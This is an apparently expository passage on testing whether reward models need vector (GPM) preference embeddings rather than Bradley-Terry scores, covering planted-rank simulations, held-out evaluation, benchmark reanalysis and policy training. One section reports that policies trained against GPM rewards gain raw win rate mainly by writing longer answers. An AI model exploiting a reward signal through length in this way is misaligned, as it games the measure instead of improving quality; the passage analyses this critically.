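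*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) derives win probabilities from a skew-symmetric matrix of approximately low rank, and its model outperforms Bradley-Terry on simulated and real data. *Recovery Guarantees for Time-varying Pairwise Comparison Matrices with Non-transitivity* (2021) bounds the error in recovering such a matrix. The bound depends on the number of comparisons, items and latent features and on the amount of noise, so a test on data constructed with a known rank should vary all four.

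The test has five steps:

1. Choose the number of responses and an even rank d. Draw d coordinates for each response from a normal distribution, and compute the scores with GPM's formula.
2. Rescale the scores so that their root mean square is 1, which corresponds to a win probability of 73 per cent. Without this step, higher ranks produce stronger preferences, which are easier to detect.
3. Turn each score into a win probability and draw independent judgements from it, with as many judgements per pair as the real dataset has.
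4. Create transitive controls in the same way, with the same number of judgements.
5. Fit Bradley-Terry and GPMs of several dimensions to every dataset. Compare their predictions with the true probabilities, and repeat the test with new random draws.

The developer should check that the planted scores contain cycles. Three random vectors in a plane form a cycle only a quarter of the time, because otherwise they all lie on one side of a line through the origin. With eight vectors, the scores contain at least one cycle 94 per cent of the time.

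Vectors drawn this way have different lengths, so a GPM with unit-length vectors may need two more coordinates than the planted rank. To avoid mistaking these extra coordinates for an effect of the data, the developer can remove the unit-length constraint from the fitted model or plant unit-length vectors.

The test needs two transitive controls. The first uses scores from a scalar reward. If a vector model appears to do better than Bradley-Terry here, the procedure favours extra dimensions even when one is enough. The second is a ranking in which the better response in every pair wins two-thirds of the time. It satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that *Feeling the Bern* (2016) assumes when estimating win probabilities from noisy comparisons. As shown earlier, the preference matrix of such a ranking has high rank without any cycles, so a vector model may achieve a lower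 loss on it than Bradley-Terry. The developer can compare that gain with the gain on real data.

The number of responses limits which ranks the test can distinguish. If each response has its own vector of unrestricted length, a GPM with d coordinates has d(2n − d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom to fit the scores among n responses.

| Model | 8 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 7 | 19 |
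| GPM, 2 coordinates | 13 | 37 |
| GPM, 4 coordinates | 22 | 70 |
| GPM, 6 coordinates | 27 | 99 |
| GPM, 8 coordinates | 28 | 124 |
| Number of pairs | 28 | 190 |

With eight responses, a six-dimensional model places only one restriction on the 28 pairwise scores, so noisy judgements will hardly ever distinguish it from an eight-dimensional model. With 20 responses, the eight-dimensional model allows the scores 25 more degrees of freedom than the six-dimensional one.

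If the procedure chooses two coordinates when the planted rank is four, the dataset is too small or too noisy for it to detect the higher rank. In that case, real preferences could still have rank four even if two coordinates work best on a real dataset of the same size.

### Testing whether a planted pattern carries over to new prompts

The test so far gives each response a free vector and doesn't involve a language model. To test the full reward model, the developer has to make the planted scores depend on the text. One way is to generate responses to many prompts in four recognisable styles, such as a list, a single paragraph, a dialogue and a table, and let style alone determine the preference. The developer then trains on some prompts and tests on the others. Unlike the labels from switched criteria, these preferences follow a rule the model can learn from the text.

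Suppose styles A, B and C form a two-thirds cycle and style D beats each of them 90 per cent of the time. When the six pairs are equally common, the best possible results on new judgements are:

| | Scalar reward | GPM with four coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, in nats | 0.509 | 0.481 |
| Accuracy against the true majority | 83.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy against single judgements | 72.8% | 78.3% |

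Noise reduces the gap in accuracy from 17 points to less than 6. Since the developer knows the true probabilities, it is better to compare the models' predictions with those than with individual judgements.

To measure memorisation, the developer scrambles the dataset by reversing the direction of the cycle on a randomly chosen half of the prompts, and labels every pair without noise. No model's expected accuracy on the cyclic pairs of new prompts can then exceed 50 per cent, because nothing in the text indicates the direction. If a GPM still scores 100 per cent on the training prompts, it can memorise cycles in a dataset of that size, so a perfect training score on the original labels is not evidence that it has learned the rule.

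## Choosing the dimension on held-out comparisons

The true probabilities behind real judgements are unknown, so the developer tests the candidate models on comparisons held out from training. The candidates are Bradley-Terry, GPMs of rank two, four and six, and a pair-input model, whose rank is unlimited. The developer then picks the smallest model whose loss on those comparisons is not clearly worse than the best.

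*EigenBench* (2025), which has language models judge each other's values, chooses a dimension in roughly this way, trying several and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. However, its dimension is the number of aspects that judges can weight differently, not an embedding dimension in GPM's sense.

### Collecting and splitting the judgements

The procedure needs fully compared sets, with several annotators judging each pair. Every pair should get about the same number of judgements. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, Bradley-Terry produces a false ranking if one pairing is more common than the others. Suppose A, B and C form the two-thirds cycle and annotators judge A against B twice as often as the other pairs. The best Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the responses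 in the order A, C, B and predicts the wrong winner for two of the three pairs.

Repeated judgements also show how much any model could improve. If two annotators judge each pair independently, half their disagreement rate estimates the lowest mean squared error any model can achieve when predicting the probabilities of single judgements. For the two-thirds cycle, annotators disagree 44 per cent of the time, so the minimum is 0.222, while a scalar reward has an error of 0.25. If Bradley-Terry already reaches the minimum on a real dataset, replacing its scalar reward with vectors cannot reduce the error further.

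For sets of eight responses, the steps are:

1. Set aside some whole prompts for tuning and others for the final test.
2. In each remaining prompt, hold out four pairs that have no response in common, with all their judgements. Each response keeps six of its seven comparisons. Use the held-out pairs of some prompts for tuning and those of the others for the final test.
3. Train every model on the remaining judgements, with the same search over settings and at least five random seeds.
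4. On the tuning data, fit one number per model that multiplies all its scores. Otherwise a model can win just because its predictions are less overconfident.
5. Compute each model's log-loss on the final test, separately for held-out pairs and held-out prompts.

Held-out pairs test whether the preferences have a low-rank pattern, because the model can use how the same two responses did against the other six. On a held-out prompt, the model has only the text. If cycles exist but nothing in the text indicates their direction, a vector model can predict held-out pairs better than a scalar model does, yet do no better on new prompts.

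Holding out some judgements of a pair and training on the rest isn't enough to choose the dimension, because a table of observed win rates would do well on that test whatever the rank of the preferences.

### How many scores a set can test

A held-out pair tests a model only if the other pairs restrict the score the model can give it. We can count these restrictions for models that fit free vectors to each prompt separately.

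The degrees of freedom listed for the planted-rank test come to 2kn − k(2k + 1) for a rank-2k model. That is fewer than its 2kn coordinates because some changes to the vectors leave every score the same. When k = 1, the score of two vectors is the area of the parallelogram between them, with a sign. Turning all the vectors, shearing them, or stretching them in one direction while shrinking them equally in another leaves these areas unchanged, which removes three degrees of freedom. In general k(2k + 1) disappear. Subtracting the remaining parameters from the n(n − 1)/2 scores leaves

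$$\frac{(n-2k)(n-2k-1)}{2}$$

restrictions, which equals the number of pairs among n − 2k responses.

| Responses | Pairs | Restrictions under Bradley-Terry | Rank two | Rank four | Rank six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 28 | 15 | 6 |

Rank two can fit any scores among three responses, and rank four can fit any scores among four, so no amount of data from sets of these sizes can show that the corresponding rank is too low.

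Rank two does make a prediction with four responses. It requires the number Q from the earlier section to be zero, so the other five scores determine the sixth:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{s(A,C)\,s(B,D) - s(A,D)\,s(B,C)}{s(C,D)}.$$

If C and D are nearly tied, the denominator is close to zero and a small error in any score causes a large error in the prediction. Larger sets of responses are therefore much better than the minimum. The number of held-out pairs also cannot exceed the number of restrictions the rank imposes. With eight responses and four pairs held out, 24 scores remain. Rank four has 22 parameters, but rank six has 27, which is too many. Testing rank six on four held-out pairs requires at least ten responses.

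These counts assume vectors of any length. A two-coordinate GPM with unit-length vectors and one scale per prompt has only n parameters, one more than Bradley-Terry, while an unrestricted rank-two model has 2n − 3. The unrestricted model might beat Bradley-Terry even if the constrained one doesn't, so the developer should remove the unit-length constraint for this comparison.

A reward model that computes its vectors from the text can learn from smaller sets of responses, as in the earlier example of four styles with two responses per prompt. But if it does no better with four coordinates than with two, the reason may be its features, and you need larger sets to tell whether the preferences themselves require rank four.

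### Comparing the losses

For each held-out judgement, the developer subtracts the vector model's loss from Bradley-Terry's. Judgements on the same prompt share responses, so an error on one response will make a model wrong on several pairs. A confidence interval for the average difference is therefore too narrow if it treats the judgements as independent. The developer instead draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set, recalculates the average difference over their judgements, and repeats this a few thousand times. The developer then takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

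Suppose every test prompt is a two-thirds cycle and the vector model predicts the exact probabilities. It gains 0.057 nats per judgement, and about 260 held-out judgements give an 80 per cent chance that a 95 per cent interval for the gain excludes zero. If only one prompt in ten is such a cycle and both models fit the rest equally well, the average gain falls to 0.0057 nats per judgement. With ten held-out judgements per prompt, the developer then needs about 330 prompts, or 3,300 judgements. A real model also estimates the vectors with some error, so the developer will need more than this.

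Because of these errors, a model that describes the preferences more accurately can predict them less well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that real game data do not follow Bradley-Terry, yet Elo still predicts them well, and that which method does best depends heavily on how sparse the data are. A goodness-of-fit test can therefore reject Bradley-Terry on a dataset where that model still has the lowest held-out loss. In that case, the developer should use the scalar reward or collect more judgements.

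### What each outcome means

| Result on held-out comparisons | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| No vector model beats Bradley-Terry | One number is enough for this amount of data | Whether the planted-rank test would have detected more |
| Rank two wins, with cyclic triples in its fitted scores | Cycles | More judgements on those triples |
| Rank two wins, with no cyclic triples | A ranking whose margins don't add up | A scalar reward with a different link or uneven noise |
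| Rank four beats rank two | A cycle plus a response that beats or loses to all of it, or a ranking with more complicated margins | Whether the majorities show that pattern |
| The pair-input model beats every GPM | High rank, or a benefit from reading both responses together | The pair-input model's own score matrix |
| A gain on held-out pairs but not on held-out prompts | A real pattern that the model can't predict from the text | More prompts or better features |

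A rank-two gain without cyclic triples has a simple geometric explanation. If no three vectors surround the origin, they all lie on one side of a line through it. We can then turn the plane and write each vector as a positive number c times (r, 1), so the score is

$$s(A,B) = c_A\,c_B\,(r_A - r_B).$$

The reward r ranks the responses, and c measures how decisive comparisons with each response are. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A and B have a c of 1, but C has a c of 0.5 because it is hard to read. The scores are then 1 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Bradley-Terry can't fit these scores, though a scalar reward predicts all three winners.

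A rank-two model may also beat a scalar reward because the logistic formula fits the data poorly. *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* (2025) gives each player a single strength but treats the function that turns two strengths into a win probability as a separate choice. A scalar reward with a flexible function is therefore a useful extra candidate. If it predicts held-out comparisons as well as the rank-two model does, the developer doesn't need vectors.

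When the pair-input model has the lower held-out loss, the developer can average its scores over both orders, as described earlier, and replace each prompt's score matrix with the closest matrix of rank two. If the loss barely changes, the preferences don't need a higher rank. In that case, the pair-input model probably did better because it could compare the two texts in detail, for instance by checking a number in one against the other.

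### Signal and noise in the spectrum

The spectrum of the score matrix, meaning its list of singular values, shows how much each additional pair of dimensions contributes. In a skew-symmetric matrix, the singular values come in equal pairs, with a single zero left over if the number of responses is odd. Each non-zero pair corresponds to one GPM block. If we take one value σ from each pair, their squares add up to the sum of the squared scores:

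$$\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}^2 = \sum_l \sigma_l^2.$$

Keeping the largest k pairs and setting the rest to zero gives the rank-2k matrix with the smallest total squared error.

| True preferences | Singular values, one per pair | Share of squared scores in the largest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds cycle | 1.20 | 100% |
| Four ranked responses, the better one always winning 2/3 of the time | 1.67, 0.29 | 97% |
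| Eight ranked responses, same win rate | 3.48, 1.04, 0.46, 0.14 | 90% |
| Two-thirds cycle and a response that beats each member 90% of the time | 3.81, 1.20 | 91% |

The ranking of eight responses has rank eight, but two dimensions account for 90 per cent of its squared scores. In the set with a dominant response, the two largest dimensions account for almost the same share, but the remainder is a real cycle. The developer therefore can't use the spectrum to tell a cycle from a ranking whose margins aren't additive, and has to look at the signs of the fitted scores instead.

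Noise alone also produces nonzero singular values. Suppose eight responses are all tied and annotators judge each pair 20 times. The estimated scores have a standard error of about 0.45, and the singular values are roughly 1.9, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.2. These fall steadily, much like those of a real pattern, and the largest exceeds the 1.20 of a two-thirds cycle. The developer would need around 50 judgements per pair to reduce the largest noise value to that level.

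To test whether a second pair of singular values is signal, the developer can fit a rank-two model, simulate judgements from it in the same numbers as the real ones, and calculate the spectrum of each simulated dataset. The second pair counts as signal if it is larger than the simulated second pair in 95 per cent of the simulations. A third pair can be tested the same way with a rank-four model. The simulations matter because estimated log-odds are much noisier for lopsided comparisons than for close ones. Their variance is more than five times as high at a true win rate of 95 per cent as at 50 per cent.

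Soft-thresholding also filters noise. It subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero. Shah and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per pair and under strong stochastic transitivity, its error goes to zero as the set of items grows, but more slowly than the best possible method's.

### Lee and Chen's limit on the singular values

Lee and Chen don't choose a rank at all. They estimate the whole score matrix $M$ for n items by maximising the likelihood of the observed comparisons, subject to a limit on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of all the singular values:

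$$\|M\|_* \le C_n\, n.$$

A matrix can satisfy the limit on the sum of its singular values with a few large ones or many small ones, so it only has to be approximately low-rank. The limit also makes the problem easier to solve than fixing the rank would. The likelihood is concave and the set of allowed matrices is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. Each step improves the fit, then soft-thresholds the singular values until their sum is back within the limit.

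With high probability, the mean squared error of the estimated win probabilities is at most a constant times

$$C_n\sqrt{\frac{1}{p_n\,n}},$$

where $p_n$ is the smallest chance that any possible comparison takes place. Lee and Chen also prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor over all the matrices the limit allows. At a fixed $C_n$ and $p_n$, four times as many items halve the error.

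Assuming strong stochastic transitivity allows faster learning. Shah and colleagues show that, with one comparison for every pair of n items, the lowest achievable error then falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that if we assume only that there are no cycles, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumptions.

Lee and Chen's simulations used 500 to 2,000 items, ranks from 2 to 20, and at most five comparisons per pair. In the sparsest setting, the chance of each possible comparison started at log(n)/n, or 0.4 per cent for 2,000 items. Their estimator had a lower error than Bradley-Terry in every setting, and its error fell as the number of items grew, while Bradley-Terry's hardly changed. At rank 20 with 2,000 items and the sparsest data, their estimator took nearly five hours per fit on average, compared with about a second for Bradley-Terry.

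The simulations favour the new estimator in two ways. Its limit is set to the true nuclear norm, which would be unknown for real data. The simulated scores also contain almost no overall ranking, because the vectors point in random directions, so a Bradley-Terry model can fit almost nothing in them. Separately, the root mean square of the scores rises from 1.4 at rank two to 4.5 at rank 20, so the increase in error at higher ranks may come partly from stronger preferences.

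For real data, Lee and Chen used professional matches in men's tennis and the computer game StarCraft II. They held out 30 per cent of the matches for testing and used a separate 20 per cent to choose the limit.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Share of pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Chosen limit, $C_n$ | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, Lee and Chen's model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
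| Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Log-likelihood, Lee and Chen's model | −1,897,946 | −333,076 |
| Log-likelihood, Bradley-Terry | −2,137,115 | −322,483 |

The new model does clearly better on StarCraft II and slightly worse on tennis. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose among units that beat each other in cycles, while tennis professionals have to be good at everything.

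The log-likelihoods should be treated with caution because they are too large in magnitude for the number of matches. If 6.4 per cent of the tennis pairs met, at most 23 times each, the training set has no more than about 384,000 matches and the test set no more than about 231,000. Giving each player a 50 per cent chance in every test match would then produce a log-likelihood no lower than about −160,000. Both models score twice as badly as that, even though they pick the winner about 65 per cent of the time. Either the published totals use a different scale from the formula, or both models made some extremely overconfident predictions. The totals therefore can't be converted into a loss per match.

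The bound on the nuclear norm limits the ranking as well as the cycles, so the tennis result is also not a clean test of transitivity. For a scalar reward, the nuclear norm is 2n times the standard deviation of the rewards. With a $C_n$ of 0.43, the rewards in a pure ranking could have a standard deviation of at most 0.215, which gives the better of two typical players only a 58 per cent chance of winning. Bradley-Terry had no such limit. A fairer test would leave the scalar reward unrestricted and limit only the remainder.

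For StarCraft II, Lee and Chen split the data by match, so the training set could include other matches between the same two players. The result shows that the model predicts further matches between players in the dataset, but it doesn't separately measure how well the model predicts matches between players who have never met. The model also ignores time, as Lee and Chen acknowledge. Players improve and decline over several years, which can look like a cycle even if there is a clear ranking at every moment.

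### Why 70 per cent of triples need not be cycles

Lee and Chen report that their fitted StarCraft II probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity in 70 per cent of the 1.25 billion possible triples of players. This criterion requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as A's against B and B's against C, so a triple can violate it without forming a cycle. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that the criterion is equivalent to the existence of a ranking in which a higher-placed item does at least as well as a lower-placed one against every opponent.

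Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time. The win rate of A against C then determines which conditions hold:

| A's win rate against C | What holds |
|---|---|
| 97.3% | Bradley-Terry |
| 90% or more | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 80% or more | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| 50% or more | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| Below 50% | None of these: the preferences form a cycle |

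A win rate from 50 to just under 90 per cent violates strong stochastic transitivity without creating a cycle. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) gives a similar example, with win rates of 90, 90 and 60 per cent. It also warns that average win rates may then give the wrong ranking.

Even random scores would violate strong stochastic transitivity in roughly 70 per cent of triples. If the three scores in a triple are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a quarter of triples are cyclic. In the rest, strong stochastic transitivity holds only when the score between the top and bottom items is the largest, which happens a third of the time. The violation rate is therefore 75 per cent, and only a third of the violations are cycles.

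Most of the StarCraft triples also lack matches between all three pairs of players. If the 1.9 per cent of pairs that met were scattered at random, only about 8,600 of the 1.25 billion triples would have them. In the other triples, the model had to infer at least one of the three preferences from matches between other pairs. To learn how many violations the model would estimate even if the true preferences had no cycles, one could simulate matches from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, fit Lee and Chen's model to them, and count the violations.

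Someone who wants evidence of cycles should test weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that a cycle violates. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) develops a test for this condition.

### Errors that hide or imitate a gain

Splitting only by prompt can hide real cycles. The vector model then fits the training prompts much better than Bradley-Terry but shows no gain on new ones, which looks like overfitting. Testing on held-out pairs from the training prompts can distinguish real cycles from overfitting, since a model that has only memorised noise will not predict those pairs either.

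Accuracy alone can hide an improvement or make a model look better than it is. In the ranking where the better response always wins two-thirds of the time, Bradley-Terry already picks every winner, so a vector model that fits the probabilities exactly lowers the loss without raising accuracy. A model that predicts 99 per cent for each of these winners also matches the majority on every pair, but its loss is 1.54 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking held-out accuracy, calibration (whether the predicted probabilities match the observed rates) and downstream behaviour.

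Unequal tuning favours the model that gets more attempts. Suppose a developer trains Bradley-Terry once and vector models with 20 combinations of dimension and learning rate, then reports the best of the 20 on the test set. If all the models are equally good and each measured loss has an independent error of 0.002 nats, the best of the 20 will appear about 0.004 nats better than Bradley-Terry. This difference is most of the gain from modelling cycles in a dataset where one prompt in ten has a two-thirds cycle. A simple check is to train a two-coordinate GPM with one coordinate fixed at 1 and no unit-length constraint. This model is equivalent to Bradley-Terry, so if it beats the baseline, the difference comes from the training.

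With a single seed, the developer can't separate the effect of the dimension from luck in training, even with the resampled interval, which covers only the choice of test prompts. One warning sign is an uneven trend, such as two dimensions doing better than four, but six doing better than either. Training loss can also reveal a problem. A GPM with four coordinates can copy any GPM with two by setting the extra block to zero, so if its training loss is higher, the optimiser has missed a better solution.

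## Reading gains on benchmarks and in trained policies

Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks of good and bad responses, or train a language model against each one and compare the results. Vector models have beaten Bradley-Terry models on both kinds of test. But a reward model can do well on either without representing cyclic preferences, so the gains may come from the loss, the training procedure or the length of the responses rather than the extra dimensions.

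### RewardBench by dimension

RewardBench has four sections: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each item has a prompt, a good response and a worse one, and a reward model gets a point if it ranks the good one higher. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four section scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry and GPM on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, starting from Gemma-2B-it and from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a rerun with the same base models and adds HRC.

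| Model | Gemma, original | Gemma, rerun | Llama, original | Llama, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| GPM, 2 coordinates | 80.33 | 80.99 | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| GPM, 4 coordinates | 80.43 | 80.79 | 91.60 | 91.08 |
| GPM, 6 coordinates | 82.29 | – | 91.86 | – |
| GPM, 8 coordinates | 81.00 | – | 91.90 | – |
| HRC 2+1 | – | 82.20 | – | 91.84 |
| HRC 4+1 | – | 81.78 | – | 91.99 |

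In the original results on Gemma, GPM beat Bradley-Terry by 5.48 points with two coordinates and by 7.44 with six. In the rerun, the lead with two coordinates was 1.23 points. GPM's score hardly changed, but Bradley-Terry's rose by almost five points. Most of that rise came from the Chat section, where Bradley-Terry went from 67.32 to 81.56 per cent. The best GPM score for Chat in the original table was 79.61 per cent.

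The likely cause is that Zhang and colleagues trained GPM with a temperature of 0.1 in the loss, which multiplies the log-odds by ten, but trained Bradley-Terry without one. The same small change to the network's weights therefore moves GPM's predictions ten times as far. With the same learning rate and only two passes over the data, their Bradley-Terry model may have learned less. The rerun trained every model at a temperature of 0.1.

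The rerun may differ in other ways, but the original ablations also suggest that something other than dimension explains the higher scores. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 versions of GPM on Gemma, varying the dimension and using or omitting the scale gate and the unit-length constraint. All 16 scored between 80.18 and 82.29, far above the original Bradley-Terry model's score and close to the rerun's.

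The remaining differences are small compared with the sampling error. The reported percentages are consistent with 358 items in Chat, 456 in Chat-Hard and 740 in Safety. If two models disagree on 10 per cent of the items, sampling error in these three sections alone gives the difference between their averages a 95 per cent margin of about 1.2 points. If they disagree on 5 per cent, the margin is 0.9 points. Llama's 0.53-point gain from using eight coordinates instead of two is well within both margins, and so are GPM's leads over Bradley-Terry in the Llama rerun.

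### Whether any item can test a cycle

A scalar reward model could get 100 per cent on RewardBench by scoring every good response 1 and every bad one 0. Each item has only two responses, so none can contain a cycle.

RewardBench 2, its successor, has four responses per prompt in most sections, one right and three wrong. A model scores a point if it puts the right response first. The Ties section has prompts with several right answers, all of which should beat the wrong ones. Rewards of 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones would again be enough for a perfect score. The benchmark doesn't rank the wrong responses against each other, so a vector model gets no credit for representing a cycle among them.

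Such a cycle can even lower a vector model's score. If a GPM with two coordinates has learned a cycle among the three wrong responses, it can't also prefer the right response to each of them.

The evaluator also needs a rule for picking a winner from pairwise scores. Suppose the right response, A, beats B, C and D with a preference score of 0.1 each, while B beats C and D with a score of 2. A wins every comparison, but B's average score is 1.3 and A's is 0.1. Under a scalar reward, the response that beats all the others also has the highest average, so the choice of rule affects only vector models. Anyone reporting scores for vector models should state which rule they used.

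### RewardBench 2, in points and in items

On RewardBench 2, GPM's advantage over Bradley-Terry nearly disappears. The averages in the table, taken from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, weight the six sections equally, although the percentages are consistent with sections of very different sizes: 475 items in Factuality, 160 in Precise Instruction Following, 183 in Math, 450 in Safety, 495 in Focus and 102 in Ties. From these sizes, we can also work out how many of the 1,865 items each model got right.

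| Model | Gemma, average | Gemma, items right | Llama, average | Llama, items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 1,166 | 70.10 | 1,422 |
| GPM, 2 coordinates | 55.32 | 1,139 | 70.08 | 1,438 |
| GPM, 4 coordinates | 56.40 | 1,161 | 69.69 | 1,434 |
| HRC 2+1 | 57.63 | 1,199 | 70.95 | 1,454 |
| HRC 4+1 | 57.12 | 1,188 | 70.67 | 1,451 |

Whether GPM beats Bradley-Terry depends on how the benchmark items are weighted. On Gemma, GPM with four coordinates has a higher average than Bradley-Terry but gets five fewer items right. On Llama, both GPMs have a lower average than Bradley-Terry but get more items right.

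If two models get different results on 15 per cent of the items, the 95 per cent margin for the difference between their scores is about 33 items. Every difference between GPM and Bradley-Terry is within that margin. HRC 2+1 leads Bradley-Terry by 33 items on Gemma and 32 on Llama, which is about equal to the margin. The margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

The results for single sections are weaker evidence. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* treats the Ties section as confirmation that HRC handles equally good answers better. On Llama, HRC scores 74.51 per cent in that section and Bradley-Terry scores 73.53 per cent, a difference of one correct item out of 102 (76 against 75).

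HRC's lead, if real, probably comes from its separate reward and not from a higher rank. HRC 2+1 and GPM with four coordinates can both reach rank four, but HRC 2+1 scores 0.76 to 1.41 points higher on both benchmarks with both base models. HRC 4+1 can reach rank six but scores lower than HRC 2+1 in three of the four comparisons.

### Separating dimension from the rest of the architecture

Zhang and colleagues use both the scale gate and the unit-length constraint in their main results. Averaging over all four combinations of the two shows whether the effect of dimension depends on that choice.

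| Coordinates | Gemma, gate and unit length | Gemma, mean of four versions | Llama, gate and unit length | Llama, mean of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.33 | 80.88 | 91.37 | 91.17 |
| 4 | 80.43 | 80.82 | 91.60 | 91.13 |
| 6 | 82.29 | 81.37 | 91.86 | 90.90 |
| 8 | 81.00 | 81.12 | 91.90 | 90.91 |

On Llama, the score rises steadily with dimension only in the version with both components. Without either, it falls from 91.50 with two dimensions to 90.39 with eight. On Gemma, the best average is only about half a point above the worst.

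The two components have no consistent effect either. In models with a scale gate, the unit-length constraint raises the score at two, four, six and eight coordinates on Llama, but on Gemma it raises the score only at six and lowers it at the other three. The Gemma results contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that the constraint consistently improves these models.

With two coordinates, neither component can directly change which response wins, so the four versions can differ on RewardBench only because they learned different weights. Their scores still vary by 1.47 points on Gemma and 0.76 on Llama, more than most of the differences between dimensions.

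*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports similar ablations for HRC on RewardBench 2. Removing the gate, reward clipping or the unit-length constraint lowers the average in nine of 12 cases, by at most 1.14 points. However, the best Llama result, 71.25, comes from HRC 4+1 without the unit-length constraint and is higher than any full HRC result. The ablations therefore don't show that any one of these components is necessary.

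None of these experiments separates the effect of embedding dimension from the effect of head size, because each extra coordinate adds another output. Each coordinate adds only about 2,000 weights to a Gemma network of over two billion, but the extra outputs may still make training easier. A suitable control would have eight outputs that a small non-linear layer combines into one reward. If this control matched an eight-coordinate GPM at the same temperature, the gain would not depend on comparing vectors.

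### Training a policy against a preference score

The language model in training is called the policy. With a scalar reward, developers can score each of the policy's responses separately. A preference score requires a second response, so developers usually compare the policy's responses with each other.

General Preference Optimization (GPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, samples K responses to a prompt and gives each its average preference score against the sample:

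$$\hat{s}(y_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y_i, y_k).$$

It then trains the policy towards a new distribution in which responses with high average scores are more likely:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat{s}(y)/\beta\big).$$

A larger β makes each step smaller. After each round, the developer samples again from the new policy. An earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), works the same way but uses the average win probability instead of the average preference score.

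In each round, even a vector model gives every response a single number, but unlike a scalar reward, this number depends on what else the policy produces. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between the average scores of two responses always equals the difference between their rewards. In the two-thirds cycle, if the policy produces A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each, the average scores are 0 for A, −0.28 for B and 0.28 for C. Training makes C more common because C beats A. Once C is common enough, B starts to gain because it beats C. All three averages are zero only when the policy produces each response a third of the time.

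Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over $T$ rounds approaches a balanced mixture of this kind, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The individual policies can still keep moving around the cycle. The paper's experiments ran for three rounds and evaluated each round's policy, not the average, so the theorem doesn't describe the policies they tested.

The usual benchmarks can't detect whether a policy balances its responses across a preference cycle. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare the policy's responses to 805 instructions with fixed responses from GPT-4-Turbo. Against a fixed opponent, the best single response does at least as well as any mixture. The developer would have to compare policies trained with different reward models against each other to find out which handles cycles better.

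### Higher win rates with longer responses

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and GPO, using reward models of two sizes. AlpacaEval reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long. After the third round, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the results were:

| Reward model size and method | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry → GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry → GPM | Increase in length |
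|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12 → 45.61 | 40.01 → 36.06 | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20 → 48.25 | 42.21 → 37.74 | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92 → 41.64 | 42.55 → 39.45 | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56 → 41.54 | 40.37 → 38.98 | 65% |

In all four comparisons, GPM raises the raw win rate but lowers the length-controlled rate. The pattern is the same with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPM was ahead on the length-controlled rate in two of the four comparisons after the first round of training, but behind in all four after the second.

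Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers, which are longer. But the policy may also have learned to write longer answers because GPM scores them higher whether or not they are better. The MT-Bench score of the policy with the longest responses supports the second explanation. GPT-4 rated its answers 7.54 out of ten, compared with 8.03 before training and 8.26 for its Bradley-Terry counterpart.

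Another version of GPO divides the change in each response's log-probability by the response's length. After one round of training this way with the 2B reward models, GPM and Bradley-Terry had nearly the same length-controlled win rate (45.55 and 45.51), although GPM's responses were still 8 per cent longer.

The table groups the GPMs by the size of their base model, not by embedding dimension, so a developer can't use it to choose the dimension.

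### HRC's changing weights

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares Bradley-Terry, GPM with four coordinates and HRC 4+1 by training policies with SPPO. It also introduces a schedule that changes the weights of HRC's two parts from round to round. In round t, the score is

$$s_t = \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\,s_{\text{reward}} + \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\,s_{\text{vector}},$$

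where λ is a number the developer chooses. The paper's default is λ = 1, so that the policy learns the overall ranking first and the cyclic preferences later.

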